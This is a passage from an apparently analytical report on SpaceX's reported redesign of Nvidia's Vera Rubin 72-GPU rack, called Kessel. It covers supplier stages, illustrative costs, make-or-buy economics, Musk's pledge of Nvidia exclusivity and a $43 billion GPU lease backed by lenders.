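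Nvidia has also moved some work to an earlier stage. Each hot chip needs a cold plate, a metal block with liquid flowing through it. In the Blackwell generation, workers fitted the cold plates during tray assembly. For Vera Rubin, the factory attaches one large plate to the Strata board at L6, so the tray maker only has to slot finished modules into place. Huang said that the cable-free design and automation had cut tray assembly from two hours to five minutes.

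A customer that doesn't buy Nvidia's L6 boards has to find someone else to fit the cold plates. The work is delicate because the channels over the GPU are a tenth of a millimeter apart, and the copper needs a layer of gold so that the liquid metal between the plate and the GPU doesn't corrode it.

| Stage | Standard Vera Rubin rack | Kessel, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chip packages | Nvidia designs and supplies them | SpaceX buys them from Nvidia |
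| Board with chips (L6) | Mainly Wistron and Foxconn, to Nvidia's design | SpaceX chooses the supplier |
| Compute tray (L10) | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, or smaller makers by hand | No manufacturer known |
| Full rack (L11) | Various server makers | No manufacturer known |

### How much of the rack Nvidia decides

A Vera Rubin compute tray has ten modules. Two Strata boards sit at the back and four network boards at the front, with a small circuit board between them. This board is called a midplane, like Kessel's, but it only connects parts within one tray, whereas Kessel's would connect all the trays. The other three modules distribute power, manage the tray, and connect it to the rest of the data center through an Nvidia processor called BlueField-4.

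Customers may replace only those last three, according to Chu and colleagues, and the replacements must have the dimensions and connectors Nvidia specifies. Most large cloud companies will probably replace BlueField-4 because it is expensive and they have their own designs.

Nvidia has only one 72-GPU rack for Rubin, but it allowed more variety in earlier generations. SemiAnalysis counted four main rack formats for GB200, the first Blackwell version, each with further customization. With GB300, the second version, cloud companies still redesigned much of the front half of the tray.

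Nvidia has a good engineering reason for this: a single design gives factories fewer ways to make mistakes, and a fix for one customer works for the others. SemiAnalysis reported at the time that the first 72-GPU racks had problems with power delivery, overheating, leaking hose couplings and complicated boards. Damaged cables inside the trays were another common fault. A single design also keeps more of each customer's spending under Nvidia's control, and it is hard to tell from outside which motive matters more.

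Nvidia describes the rack as open. In October 2025 it said it would contribute the rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group founded by Meta that shares hardware designs. More than 50 companies were then preparing to supply systems and parts based on MGX, Nvidia's reference architecture for racks. ServerNews reports that Nvidia has since published open specifications for the Vera Rubin racks as MGX 1.2.

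An open specification lets a manufacturer make a power shelf or a metal chassis that fits the rack without asking Nvidia for the measurements. Customers can then choose between suppliers for such parts, but they can't change the layout and still use everyone else's parts. SpaceX could use the MGX specifications for any parts of the rack that Kessel doesn't change, but they would help less with Kessel's midplane and new tray layout.

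### How Amazon and Meta changed Nvidia's racks

Other large buyers have altered Nvidia's racks. ServerNews reports that Amazon gave up the compactness of the GB300 NVL72 to depend less on Nvidia. Chu and colleagues mention a Vera Rubin version with a separate box for Amazon's own network cards, called Nitro. Amazon still uses Nvidia's cards in many of its GB300 racks.

Meta spread a GB200 system over six racks, including two linked 36-GPU racks, so that it could use air cooling, according to ServerNews. Many data centers at the time had no equipment for cooling a 120-kilowatt rack with liquid. For Vera Rubin, Chu and colleagues expect Meta to put batteries and network switches in a neighboring rack, with thick copper bars carrying power between the racks.

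Both companies adapted the rack to their existing buildings and networks, mostly by changing the power, the cooling and the network that leads out of the rack. Chu and colleagues expect SpaceX's AI division to do some of this too, by choosing its own cables for the network between racks. Kessel would go further by changing the GPU boards' supplier and the NVLink wiring, the parts Nvidia has kept most firmly to itself.

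### What SpaceX would buy separately

According to IT之家, SpaceX would buy chip packages from Nvidia, but not its L6 compute boards, and obtain everything else itself. 马 gives a longer list of what Nvidia would still supply, with GPUs, CPUs, switches and network components. "Switches" could mean bare switch chips or finished switch boards. The difference is considerable because Nvidia's present switch board has 32 layers.

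SpaceX would then need someone to make an equivalent of the Strata board, which would be difficult. The board can draw about 4,800 watts, as much as half a rack of ordinary servers. Chu and colleagues describe power arriving at 50 volts and dropping to 12, then to about one volt, before it reaches the chips. At one volt, 4,800 watts means nearly 5,000 amperes, all within a few centimeters of the processors. The board must also carry the NVLink signals with very little loss.

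SpaceX might have a factory build Nvidia's existing board design and choose only the suppliers of the smaller components, or it might design a new board, which would give it more freedom but much more work. It isn't clear from any of the accounts of Kessel which it would do. Wistron or Foxconn could build either version, so the boards might come from the same factory as before, with SpaceX as the customer instead of Nvidia.

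### What SpaceX would gain

The first gain is bargaining power. A company that buys the parts separately, rather than a finished board at a single price, can seek offers from several manufacturers and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin on parts that Nvidia buys from others. ServerNews notes that SpaceX could choose the circuit-board makers, component suppliers and assembly companies.

Designing its own hardware could help SpaceX more in orbit than on the ground. On the ground, four power shelves in each rack turn alternating current from the grid into direct current at 50 volts. Solar panels already produce direct current, so a satellite doesn't need that conversion. SpaceX may also want boards with different materials or a different shape. But it could make some of these changes and still buy Nvidia's boards. For example, it could remove the power shelves without changing the boards, because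 the shelves are outside the trays. Skipping L6 makes sense mainly if SpaceX wants to change the board or pay less for it.

No prices for Kessel's parts are public, so the possible saving can only be illustrated. The order that Musk denied in July, $52 billion for about 13,000 racks, would have implied a price of $4 million per rack. Suppose Nvidia's silicon accounts for 80% of that price and SpaceX gets the rest, worth $800,000, for 15% less (both percentages are invented). SpaceX would then save $120,000 per rack, or 3% of the price, which comes to $1.56 billion over 13,000 racks.

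Designing and testing a new rack costs roughly the same whether SpaceX builds a hundred or ten thousand, so savings alone could never justify the project for a few satellites. If development cost $100 million (also an invented figure), it would add $1 million per rack with 100 racks and about $7,700 per rack with 13,000.

SpaceX may well need that many racks on the ground. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that the company now aims for about 13 gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2027 and had 3.6 gigawatts of it under construction in November. Nvidia assumes that a whole site needs 180 kilowatts per 72 GPUs. At that rate, 13 gigawatts would power about 72,000 racks, and saving $120,000 on each would total $8.7 billion. SpaceX is unlikely to fill all of that capacity with Kessel, but the savings from filling even part of it would pay for a lot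 of engineering.

### What could use up the saving

Nvidia's pricing is the biggest uncertainty. As the only maker of Rubin GPUs, Nvidia could charge more for a bare package to recover the profit it would lose by not selling the board. SpaceX's saving therefore depends partly on the price Nvidia agrees to. A very large order gives SpaceX some leverage, but Musk's statement that the company will use Nvidia's GPUs exclusively reduces it.

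Memory could also make the rack more expensive. A Rubin GPU's fast memory is inside its package, but the CPU's memory sits on the Strata board in plug-in modules, which can hold about 55 terabytes per rack. Chu and colleagues estimated in February that Nvidia paid $6.77 per gigabyte because of its huge orders, while the usual contract price was $10.63. At the contract price, a full set of modules would cost SpaceX about $213,000 more per rack than it costs Nvidia, well above the $120,000 saving. With the smallest modules, the difference would still be about $142,000.

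The real loss would be smaller than this, because Nvidia presumably adds a margin when it resells the memory. SpaceX could also negotiate a discount or keep buying memory through Nvidia. Chu and colleagues assumed a price of $8.70 for AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and at that price a full set would cost about $107,000 more than Nvidia pays. Cutting out an intermediary is not always cheaper, since one that buys for the whole industry may get lower prices than a single customer can.

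The midplane also adds a cost. Suppose that making one board costs $50,000 (an invented figure), whether or not it works. With the 66% yield from the earlier example, each good board costs about $76,000, which leaves $44,000 of the saving. With a 43% yield, each good board costs about $116,000, which leaves only $4,000. SpaceX would no longer have to buy the cable cartridges, so it could afford to spend somewhat more on each good board, but whether the rack is cheaper or more expensive could easily depend on the yield.

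Late delivery may cost more than scrap. Chu and colleagues put the capital cost of a Vera Rubin NVL72 at $3.28 per GPU per hour for a large cloud company, assuming a four-year life. That is about $5,700 a day for 72 GPUs. If finished trays wait three weeks for a midplane, the capital cost of the delay uses up the whole $120,000. SpaceX would probably lose even more in income from not running the rack.

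Meanwhile, competitors would be installing the standard version. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* reports that eight cloud companies were due to receive Rubin systems from the autumn and that factories assembling such racks were already very busy. SpaceX can limit the damage by buying ordinary NVL72 racks until Kessel works. It would pay for two designs for a while, but its data centers would still have working racks if the midplane failed.

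SpaceX would also become responsible for making the parts work together, a risk that 马 says Nvidia currently bears. If a GPU fails on a board that Nvidia supplied, the customer only has to deal with Nvidia. On a SpaceX board, the chip, power supply, cold plate or soldering could be at fault, and the suppliers may disagree about which it was. SpaceX would have to do much of the testing for orbit anyway. In its share prospectus, the company says it plans to test computing hardware extensively on Earth so that early failures happen before launch.

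### What Nvidia would lose

Each Kessel rack would contain as many Nvidia GPUs and CPUs as a standard rack, so Nvidia would keep its most valuable sales. It would lose the board sales and, as 马 adds, some of its influence over board suppliers. That influence is useful because a company that orders boards, laminate and memory for most of the AI industry can get lower prices and ask for scarce materials first.

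One customer would make little difference to Nvidia. Chu and colleagues value the whole Rubin buildout at about $500 billion, so even the $52 billion order that Musk denied would have been about a tenth of it. The greater danger for Nvidia is that Amazon, Meta or Microsoft might ask for the same terms. These companies buy enough for their own boards to be worthwhile, and they already design parts of their trays.

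ServerNews also suggests that Nvidia could benefit. Large cloud companies increasingly use their own AI chips, but a company that can build its own rack around Nvidia's GPUs has less reason to switch. Nvidia might reasonably prefer selling only the chips to losing the customer. All of this depends on Kessel working, since other companies won't want to copy the rack if it is late and no cheaper.

### When to make and when to buy

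SpaceX faces what economists call a make-or-buy decision. A company is vertically integrated to the extent that it makes things it could have bought. Kessel would be backward integration, which extends toward suppliers, as when a bakery mills its own flour. Forward integration extends toward customers, as when the bakery opens shops.

The classic explanation of why companies make some things and buy others comes from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 paper *The Nature of the Firm*. Coase asked why companies exist if markets are efficient. He answered that using a market has costs, because someone has to find a supplier, negotiate a price and write a contract. Managing work inside a company also has costs, which rise as the company grows. A company should therefore take on another activity only if organizing it internally costs less than buying it.

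Oliver Williamson later explained why these costs are so much higher for some goods than for others. He mainly pointed to asset specificity, the degree to which an investment is useful only for one trading partner. Once a factory has bought special machinery for a single customer, that customer can demand a lower price because the factory has nobody else to sell to. The customer can also be trapped if no other factory can make the part. Both sides foresee this, and they may become one company because no contract can cover everything that might go wrong. Williamson expected the problem to be worse when the future is uncertain and the two sides trade often.

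Many companies buy the same GPU, so Nvidia can spread its enormous development cost over all of them, and no single buyer could make one as cheaply. Kessel's midplane, by contrast, would fit only Kessel, or perhaps also Kyber Galaxy. Williamson's theory therefore suggests that SpaceX should buy GPUs and either make the midplane itself or tie the manufacturer closely to SpaceX, for instance by paying for the special equipment. The reports say SpaceX is choosing outside suppliers for the rest of the rack, and they don't name a manufacturer for the midplane. If only one company turns out to be able to make it, SpaceX will have replaced its dependence on Nvidia's boards with dependence on that manufacturer.

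### Rockets, satellites and data centers

SpaceX treats vertical integration as one of its main strengths. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, lists "extreme vertical integration" as part of its business model. The S-1 is the form in which SpaceX had to describe its business and risks to investors before its shares went on sale.

The claim is strongest for rockets. SpaceX designs, builds, launches and refurbishes them, and it makes their engines. An engine for a reusable rocket is a highly specific asset, because hardly anyone else could use it. In the filing, SpaceX cites a NASA figure of about $2,700 per kilogram for launches on the first Falcon 9 in 2010, compared with a historical average of $18,500. SpaceX first landed a booster in 2015, so reuse cannot explain that difference. In-house production is a plausible reason, but SpaceX also started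 with a new design and far fewer old commitments than its competitors.

SpaceX takes a similar approach to satellites. It had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit in March 2026, and it makes them with what it calls limited reliance on outside suppliers. It designs some of their chips and developed the terminals customers put on their roofs. With Starlink, SpaceX also expanded toward the customer, becoming a large and regular user of its own rockets.

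SpaceX owns and runs its data center buildings. It brought the first part of its Colossus site in Memphis into service in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91. It compares these times with a benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center, which is a little unfair because the first Colossus cluster went into an existing factory. The speed is still impressive, and it comes from the company's control over construction.

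Inside those buildings, SpaceX's integration has so far largely stopped at the rack. Its most important bottleneck, chip supply, is outside the company, although it tells investors that owning the computing infrastructure "eliminates external bottlenecks". Elsewhere in its filing, quoted by Tom's Hardware, SpaceX warns that orbital AI needs "significantly more" chips than the company can currently get. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026) reports that SpaceX also lacks long-term contracts with many of its direct chip suppliers.

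SpaceX's spending on AI helps explain why it would look at racks and boards next. It invested $12.7 billion of capital in AI in 2025, compared with $8 billion in rockets and satellite internet combined. It invested another $7.7 billion in AI in the first quarter of 2026 alone. At that level of spending, saving even a few percent on the price of a rack is worth some effort.

### SpaceX's own chips

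SpaceX also plans to go further up the supply chain than Kessel would take it, and its filing lists designing and manufacturing its own chips among its growth strategies. The company expects these chips to lower the cost of computing over time, and it points to its experience with chips for Starlink. That experience is only a start, because a chip that routes data in a satellite is much easier to design than a competitor to Rubin.

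The manufacturing part of the plan is Terafab, which SpaceX announced with Tesla, Musk's electric-car company, in March 2026. The chipmaker Intel joined in April. Their long-term goal is to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year. At 1,800 watts per chip, that would be more than 550 million Rubin-type GPUs. SpaceX's stated reasons for the project include possible chip shortages and a wish for chips designed for conditions in space.

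Very little of this was binding in the spring. SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and still had to negotiate timetables and spending. Neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project, according to the part of the filing quoted by TechRadar. Electrek (2026) found the sequence suspicious: SpaceX announced Terafab in March, added Intel in April and then featured the project prominently in its share-offering document in May. The suspicion is understandable, but the warnings alone don't show that SpaceX lacked serious intentions, because companies must list even unlikely risks in such a document.

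In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced that SpaceX would build a semiconductor plant in Grimes County, with an investment of more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 new jobs, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Gov. Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion in Grimes County* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* gives a planned size of 100 million square feet, or about nine square kilometers, and describes the $16.8 billion as an initial investment. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the site will probably also have a data center, which SpaceX would rent to other companies.

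Making the most advanced chips is harder than securing money and land. It takes more than a thousand steps with almost atomic precision, and The Star notes that even Nvidia leaves this to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which has spent years and billions of dollars learning how. SpaceX expects to keep buying much of its computing hardware from others and warns that Terafab may fail.

Terafab is therefore unlikely to supply the first Starmind satellites. Abbott made his announcement only two days after Musk had promised to use Nvidia's GPUs exclusively, but the two plans are largely compatible, because Nvidia can supply the chips SpaceX needs in 2027 while SpaceX works on its own for later. Kessel might even be useful preparation, because SpaceX could later put its own chips into the same trays and cooling, though a new chip would need a different board. This is speculation, since neither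 the prospectus nor the reports on Kessel connect the two projects.

### Whether Kessel is vertical integration

Kessel looks like a weak case of integration if one measures it by the money that stays inside SpaceX. In the illustration above, Nvidia still receives four fifths of the rack's price. Other suppliers would receive most of the rest, because SpaceX would buy the circuit boards, connectors and perhaps the assembly from them. Using more suppliers wouldn't necessarily mean that SpaceX makes more of the rack itself.

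That measure is too narrow, since Nvidia itself would hardly pass it. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and Foxconn and Wistron assemble its boards. Nvidia still does valuable work between the chip and the rack. It decides how the parts fit together, selects and pressures suppliers, tests the result and takes responsibility when something leaks. With Kessel, SpaceX would take over much of this work, which it currently pays Nvidia to do. That counts as backward integration under the make-or-buy definition.

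How much design work SpaceX would take in-house depends on the compute board. If SpaceX designs its own, it needs engineers who understand the power, cooling and signals around a Rubin GPU about as well as Nvidia's do. If it has a factory copy Nvidia's board with cheaper components, the change is mostly in purchasing. The midplane would require design work in either case.

SpaceX would also still depend on Nvidia's decisions. NVLink is Nvidia's technology, and the chips' power and cooling needs determine much of the board's design. When Nvidia releases a new generation, SpaceX would have to redesign the rack or keep using older chips. SpaceX has much more freedom with its rocket engines, because it controls both the engine and the rocket.

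The evidence suggests that SpaceX handles Kessel's design, purchasing and testing, but there is little sign so far that it does any manufacturing. The orbital version is even less of an in-house product. According to StorageReview, Nvidia and SpaceX intend it to use the same architecture and software as the ground version. SpaceX would share the computer's engineering with Nvidia and have full control only over the satellite around it.

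## Commercial ties between SpaceX and Nvidia

SpaceX tied itself more closely to Nvidia while it was apparently designing its own rack. In June 2026 it was presenting a satellite that could carry any maker's chips. By August Musk had said SpaceX would use only Nvidia chips, and by November lenders were backing a plan for SpaceX to lease $43 billion worth of them.

### What Musk said in August

In June, after Nvidia congratulated SpaceX on its stock-market listing, Musk said publicly that he wanted to deepen the partnership, according to Wccftech's *Trillionaire Elon Musk Wants To Take His Partnership With NVIDIA*. AI1 was still open to other suppliers at the time.

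On 4 August SpaceX posted that it was working with Nvidia on AI1's computing payload, and that every Starmind satellite would carry Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs. Leong (2026) reproduces the post in *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*. On a call with investors the same day, Musk said the company had "decided to build exclusively on Nvidia" because it considered Vera Rubin the best architecture, and added, "So we're exclusive to Nvidia," according to the captions that SpaceX (2026) published with the recording. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) quotes the first statement in nearly the same words. Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX "has committed" to Nvidia's GPUs.

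The exclusivity seems to cover both satellites and data centers on the ground, since Musk was describing all of SpaceX's future computing capacity. He did not say how long it would last, how much SpaceX had to buy or what would happen if it bought from another supplier. The exclusivity changes little about the machines SpaceX already has. Its Colossus clusters run on three types of Nvidia system, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

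Morningstar's *SpaceX earnings* left open whether the exclusivity meant a retreat from SpaceX's plan to make its own chips. The announcement of the Texas chip plant two days later suggests it did not. Musk may have meant only that SpaceX would not buy GPUs from Nvidia's competitors.

Musk also told investors that SpaceX expected to use its optimized NVL72 "on the ground as well as in orbit", because it would be a "radical simplification" of the normal rack and cost less. The written announcements of that month left this out. Musk didn't mention a midplane or the name Kessel, but he spoke three months before SemiAnalysis described a simplified 72-GPU rack for the same two places, and his remarks are the best evidence from either company that such a project existed. They also make it much less likely that Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are unrelated projects. Both probably come from one design, which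 Musk had described in public before either name was known.

On 24 August Nvidia announced that SpaceX's AI division would buy Vera CPUs separately, in addition to those that come with Rubin GPUs. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, spend part of their time running code and handling files between calls to the model. CPUs do this work, and the GPUs may sit idle until it is finished. Nvidia says Vera completes such tasks up to 1.8 times faster than x86 processors, the kind Intel and AMD sell. StorageReview wants to test that figure itself. The purchase matters commercially because several other companies make good server CPUs, and Musk's promise about GPUs did not require SpaceX to buy Nvidia's CPUs.

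### How much SpaceX needs Nvidia

SpaceX measures its computing capacity in gigawatts, by the power its machines are rated to use.

| Date | Capacity |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.4 gigawatts |
| March 2026 | 1 gigawatt |
| June 2026 | 1.4 gigawatts |
| End of 2026, planned | Over 2 gigawatts |
| End of 2027, as planned in August | Closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5 |

By September the company was adding 660,000 GPUs within the year, for a total of nearly 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). The target for 2027 would require far more. Nvidia plans for 180 kilowatts per 72 GPUs, including cooling and networks, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, growing from 2 gigawatts to 7.5, the lowest number closer to 10 than to 5, would take about 2.2 million GPUs, and growing to 10 would take 3.2 million. The Decoder also puts the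 requirement at over two million. SpaceX has since raised its estimate to about 13 gigawatts, and Knuhtsen and colleagues said in November that they had identified more than 9 gigawatts of that.

Musk wants the supply of chips to be the only limit on SpaceX's growth, because idle power equipment costs much less than idle GPUs. He told investors that SpaceX was aiming for 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027 and expected to achieve about 15. If the plan works, SpaceX's growth will depend on Nvidia's deliveries. Musk said SpaceX had an "understanding with Nvidia" that it would receive a very significant percentage of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. An understanding is weaker than a contract, and he didn't give the percentage.

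### The order that Musk denied

In July, Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported that SpaceX had hired Foxconn to build more than 13,000 racks with GB300 chips, the generation before Vera Rubin. According to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, the newspaper wrote that Dell and Supermicro had previously split SpaceX's orders, and that Foxconn and SpaceX would turn to AI data centers in space next.

The $52 billion price was an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of racks by about $4 million each (金融界, *是假新闻！马斯克否认SpaceX(SPCX.US)向富士康订购520亿美元英伟达(NVDA.US)AI服务器*, 2026). Foxconn and Nvidia did not comment. Musk called the story "fake news" (Hsiao, *Musk brands US$52 billion SpaceX-Foxconn Nvidia server order 'fake news'*, 2026).

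In his short reply, he did not specify what was wrong with the story. The quantity was not absurd, since 13,000 racks hold 936,000 GPUs and SpaceX was already planning to add 660,000 in 2026. The story could have been wrong about the manufacturer, the price or whether there was a firm order. Even if the order was real, it would be weak evidence about Kessel, which uses a later generation of chips.

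### How much Nvidia needs SpaceX

Neither company appears to publish SpaceX's share of Nvidia's sales, but their accounts give a rough upper limit. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure from April to June. Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion in its closest quarter, which ended in July. If all of SpaceX's spending had gone to Nvidia, it would have been 16% of that revenue. The share must have been lower, because the money also paid for buildings, power equipment and the work of server makers.

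SpaceX's share of Nvidia's revenue could rise sharply. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, or at least $300 billion in 2027. If half of that went to Nvidia, a share chosen only for illustration, it would equal 39% of Nvidia's revenue at its mid-2026 rate. The actual percentage would be smaller because Nvidia's sales are growing fast, but SpaceX would still be one of its most important customers.

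Nvidia also owns part of SpaceX. It held about 122.8 million shares on 30 June, worth nearly $21 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The stake began as an investment in xAI. Fortune mentions up to $2 billion in 2025, and TechSpot mentions $10 billion in January 2026. The investment became SpaceX stock when SpaceX and xAI merged.

Nvidia's holding is large in dollars but is only about 1% of SpaceX, which the stock market valued at $2.11 trillion on its first day of trading. That is too small to give Nvidia control or to make up for lost sales. If Kessel saved SpaceX $1 billion at Nvidia's expense, Nvidia's share of the benefit would be about $10 million. Nvidia's profit from selling chips matters far more to it than its profit as a shareholder.

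### The $43 billion lease

SpaceX can't pay for $300 billion of data centers in a year from its own savings. It had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June and was investing $18.4 billion a quarter. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Nvidia to help with financing and thought this was probably why Musk had declared SpaceX exclusive to Nvidia. Before that, SpaceX had actively considered Google's TPUs and AMD's GPUs.

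Later events are consistent with their guess but don't prove it. *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal* (Blake, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial firms, including Apollo and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. In October the Financial Times reported that SpaceX was in early talks to borrow about $40 billion for Nvidia chips. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says Apollo was leading the deal, with about $10 billion in bank loans and $30 billion in investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. By late November the total had reached $43 billion.

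Most of the terms are private. The outline in Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, together with the way such leases normally work, suggests the following steps:

1. A separate company borrows the money from banks and investors.
2. That company buys the chips, so Nvidia gets its money at the start.
3. SpaceX uses the chips and pays rent every quarter for five years.
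4. The separate company uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans.
5. If SpaceX stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and sell them or rent them to somebody else.

The contract is a "hell-or-high-water" lease, meaning that SpaceX must pay the rent whatever happens, even if the chips break, become obsolete or stand idle. Lenders like such clauses because they only have to judge SpaceX's ability to pay, not how useful the chips will be in four years.

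At an interest rate of 6%, close to what SpaceX pays on its bonds, repaying $43 billion over five years would take about $2.5 billion a quarter. SpaceX's whole AI business had revenue of $2.6 billion in the second quarter. The company expects that revenue to grow quickly, partly from renting computing power to Google and Anthropic, which are among its largest customers. Both can cancel with 90 days' notice, as a July article in Fortune (2026) points out, but SpaceX would still owe fixed rent for the full five years.

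Nvidia carries little of this risk unless it has promised to support the chips' resale value. Blake reports that Nvidia guarantees up to 25% of that value in some deals, but it is unknown whether it does so here. Jensen Huang has argued that the chips are very safe collateral because they stay productive for seven or eight years, whereas most lenders assume four. However, Huang has an interest in selling the chips, and lenders have good reason to be more cautious because Nvidia regularly releases much faster ones.

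### Why lenders want the chips to stay on Earth

Collateral is useful only if the lender can seize it. *SpaceX Lenders Horrified at Elon's Genius Idea* (Wilkins, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that the lenders would treat chips in orbit as practically lost. After a default, they could in principle take legal ownership of a working satellite and rent out its computer, but they would still need somebody to fly it and carry its data. That would probably be SpaceX, the borrower that had defaulted.

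An earlier draft of the deal would have let the banks challenge a launch in court. Nobody outside the deal knows whether the final version would. Morales reports that it may contain no written promise to keep the chips on the ground.

The danger depends on how many chips SpaceX launches. At $4 million per rack, $43 billion would pay for about 10,750 racks. Each Starmind satellite would carry one rack, or roughly 0.01% of the collateral. A few test satellites would hardly matter, but a thousand would remove about 9%. SpaceX could avoid the problem by buying the chips for its satellites with its own money.

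Kessel could worry lenders even if it were used only on Earth. Many data centers can use a standard NVL72, but a rack with SpaceX's own boards and midplane would have fewer buyers, and they would depend on SpaceX for spare parts. The GPUs are also soldered to the boards, which would make them harder to resell separately. This is an inference, as none of the reports on the lease mentions Kessel, but the concern would give SpaceX a reason to put leased chips in standard racks and use Kessel for chips it owns.

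### Why SpaceX would design its own rack

IT之家's headline calls Kessel "de-Nvidia-ization" at the level of the server rack. The term fits the boards and wiring, which SpaceX would buy elsewhere, but not the whole relationship. SpaceX dropped its plans for other companies' GPUs, chose Nvidia's CPUs when it didn't have to, and is borrowing heavily to get more Nvidia hardware, which is the opposite of what a company preparing to leave its supplier would do. The chip plant could eventually take business from Nvidia, but Kessel doesn't depend on the plant.

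Kessel could also be a bargaining tool. A buyer that can design its own boards can refuse to pay too much for Nvidia's, even if it never builds many. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though, because Musk announced the redesigned rack and the exclusivity in the same speech, and a buyer usually makes threats before it commits. SpaceX may have won the right to redesign the rack, along with chips and financing, in return for exclusivity. That would make sense for both sides, but no terms of the agreement are public.

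Large buyers such as Amazon and Meta often change Nvidia's racks, and SpaceX is now in their class. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues compare its planned spending for 2027 with what they expect from Amazon's cloud business and Google. SpaceX's size as a buyer explains why it would want a cheaper rack on the ground and why Nvidia would listen, but not why Nvidia is helping to design one. An important difference is that Amazon and Google have their own AI chips to fall back on.

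The evidence best fits a division of labor between partners. Nvidia said in August that both companies were adapting the NVL72 for orbit, and in December it announced the joint result. SpaceX knows about launch, radiators and building satellites in large numbers, while Nvidia knows how to make 72 GPUs work as one computer. For the ground version, SpaceX probably also wants to save money, as any large buyer would. Nvidia has never publicly confirmed a ground version, so its role in that version is less certain.

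### What exclusivity does to SpaceX's position

Because SpaceX has ruled out other suppliers, it cannot credibly threaten to switch to AMD or Google, at least for now, and so loses its best argument for a lower price. Bavto (2026), writing for people who build and lease data centers, warns that with a single supplier, a delay at Nvidia or one of its manufacturers could hold up SpaceX's entire expansion. The exclusivity is also one-sided, since Nvidia still sells to all of SpaceX's competitors and plans to offer the design of the orbital computer to other space companies.

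SpaceX may still have made a good trade, because early delivery is worth more to it than a discount. Bret Johnsen, its chief financial officer, said that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year. At that rate, equipment earns at least a twelfth of its cost every month, so getting it a month earlier is worth as much as a discount of about 8%. Musk also expects the shortage to last. He estimated that memory production was growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200%.

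The same arithmetic shows that Kessel is riskier. A $4 million rack that pays for itself within a year earns at least $11,000 a day, so the illustrative saving of $120,000 per rack would disappear if SpaceX's own design arrived 11 days later than the standard one.

The promise may also be easier to break than it sounds, because Musk stated no term or penalty and SpaceX could test other chips again once supplies improve. But the longer SpaceX builds on Nvidia's hardware, the more software it will have to rewrite if it leaves, and a rack designed around Rubin would be of limited use with AMD's GPUs.

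### What Nvidia gains

Nvidia would probably give up little profit by letting SpaceX buy its boards elsewhere. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the quarter to July, so its products cost a quarter of its revenue to make. It probably earns a much lower margin on the boards and cold plates that it buys from other manufacturers.

In return, Nvidia gets a test of the midplane, partly at SpaceX's expense. Nvidia needs the same kind of board for its Kyber rack. If SpaceX and its suppliers learn to make a smaller version in large numbers, some of the same factories could use that experience to fill Nvidia's orders. Nvidia can still sell SpaceX ordinary racks if the effort fails.

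Nvidia kept control of the software that SpaceX's programs will run on and the NVLink interconnect that its GPUs will use to communicate, which matter most to Nvidia's future sales. SpaceX can move the trays and replace the cables, but Nvidia said in the August release that the adapted system would preserve "a common NVIDIA architecture and software ecosystem". Another chipmaker that wanted SpaceX's business would have to replace both the software and NVLink, and offering a cheaper circuit board would not help it do so.
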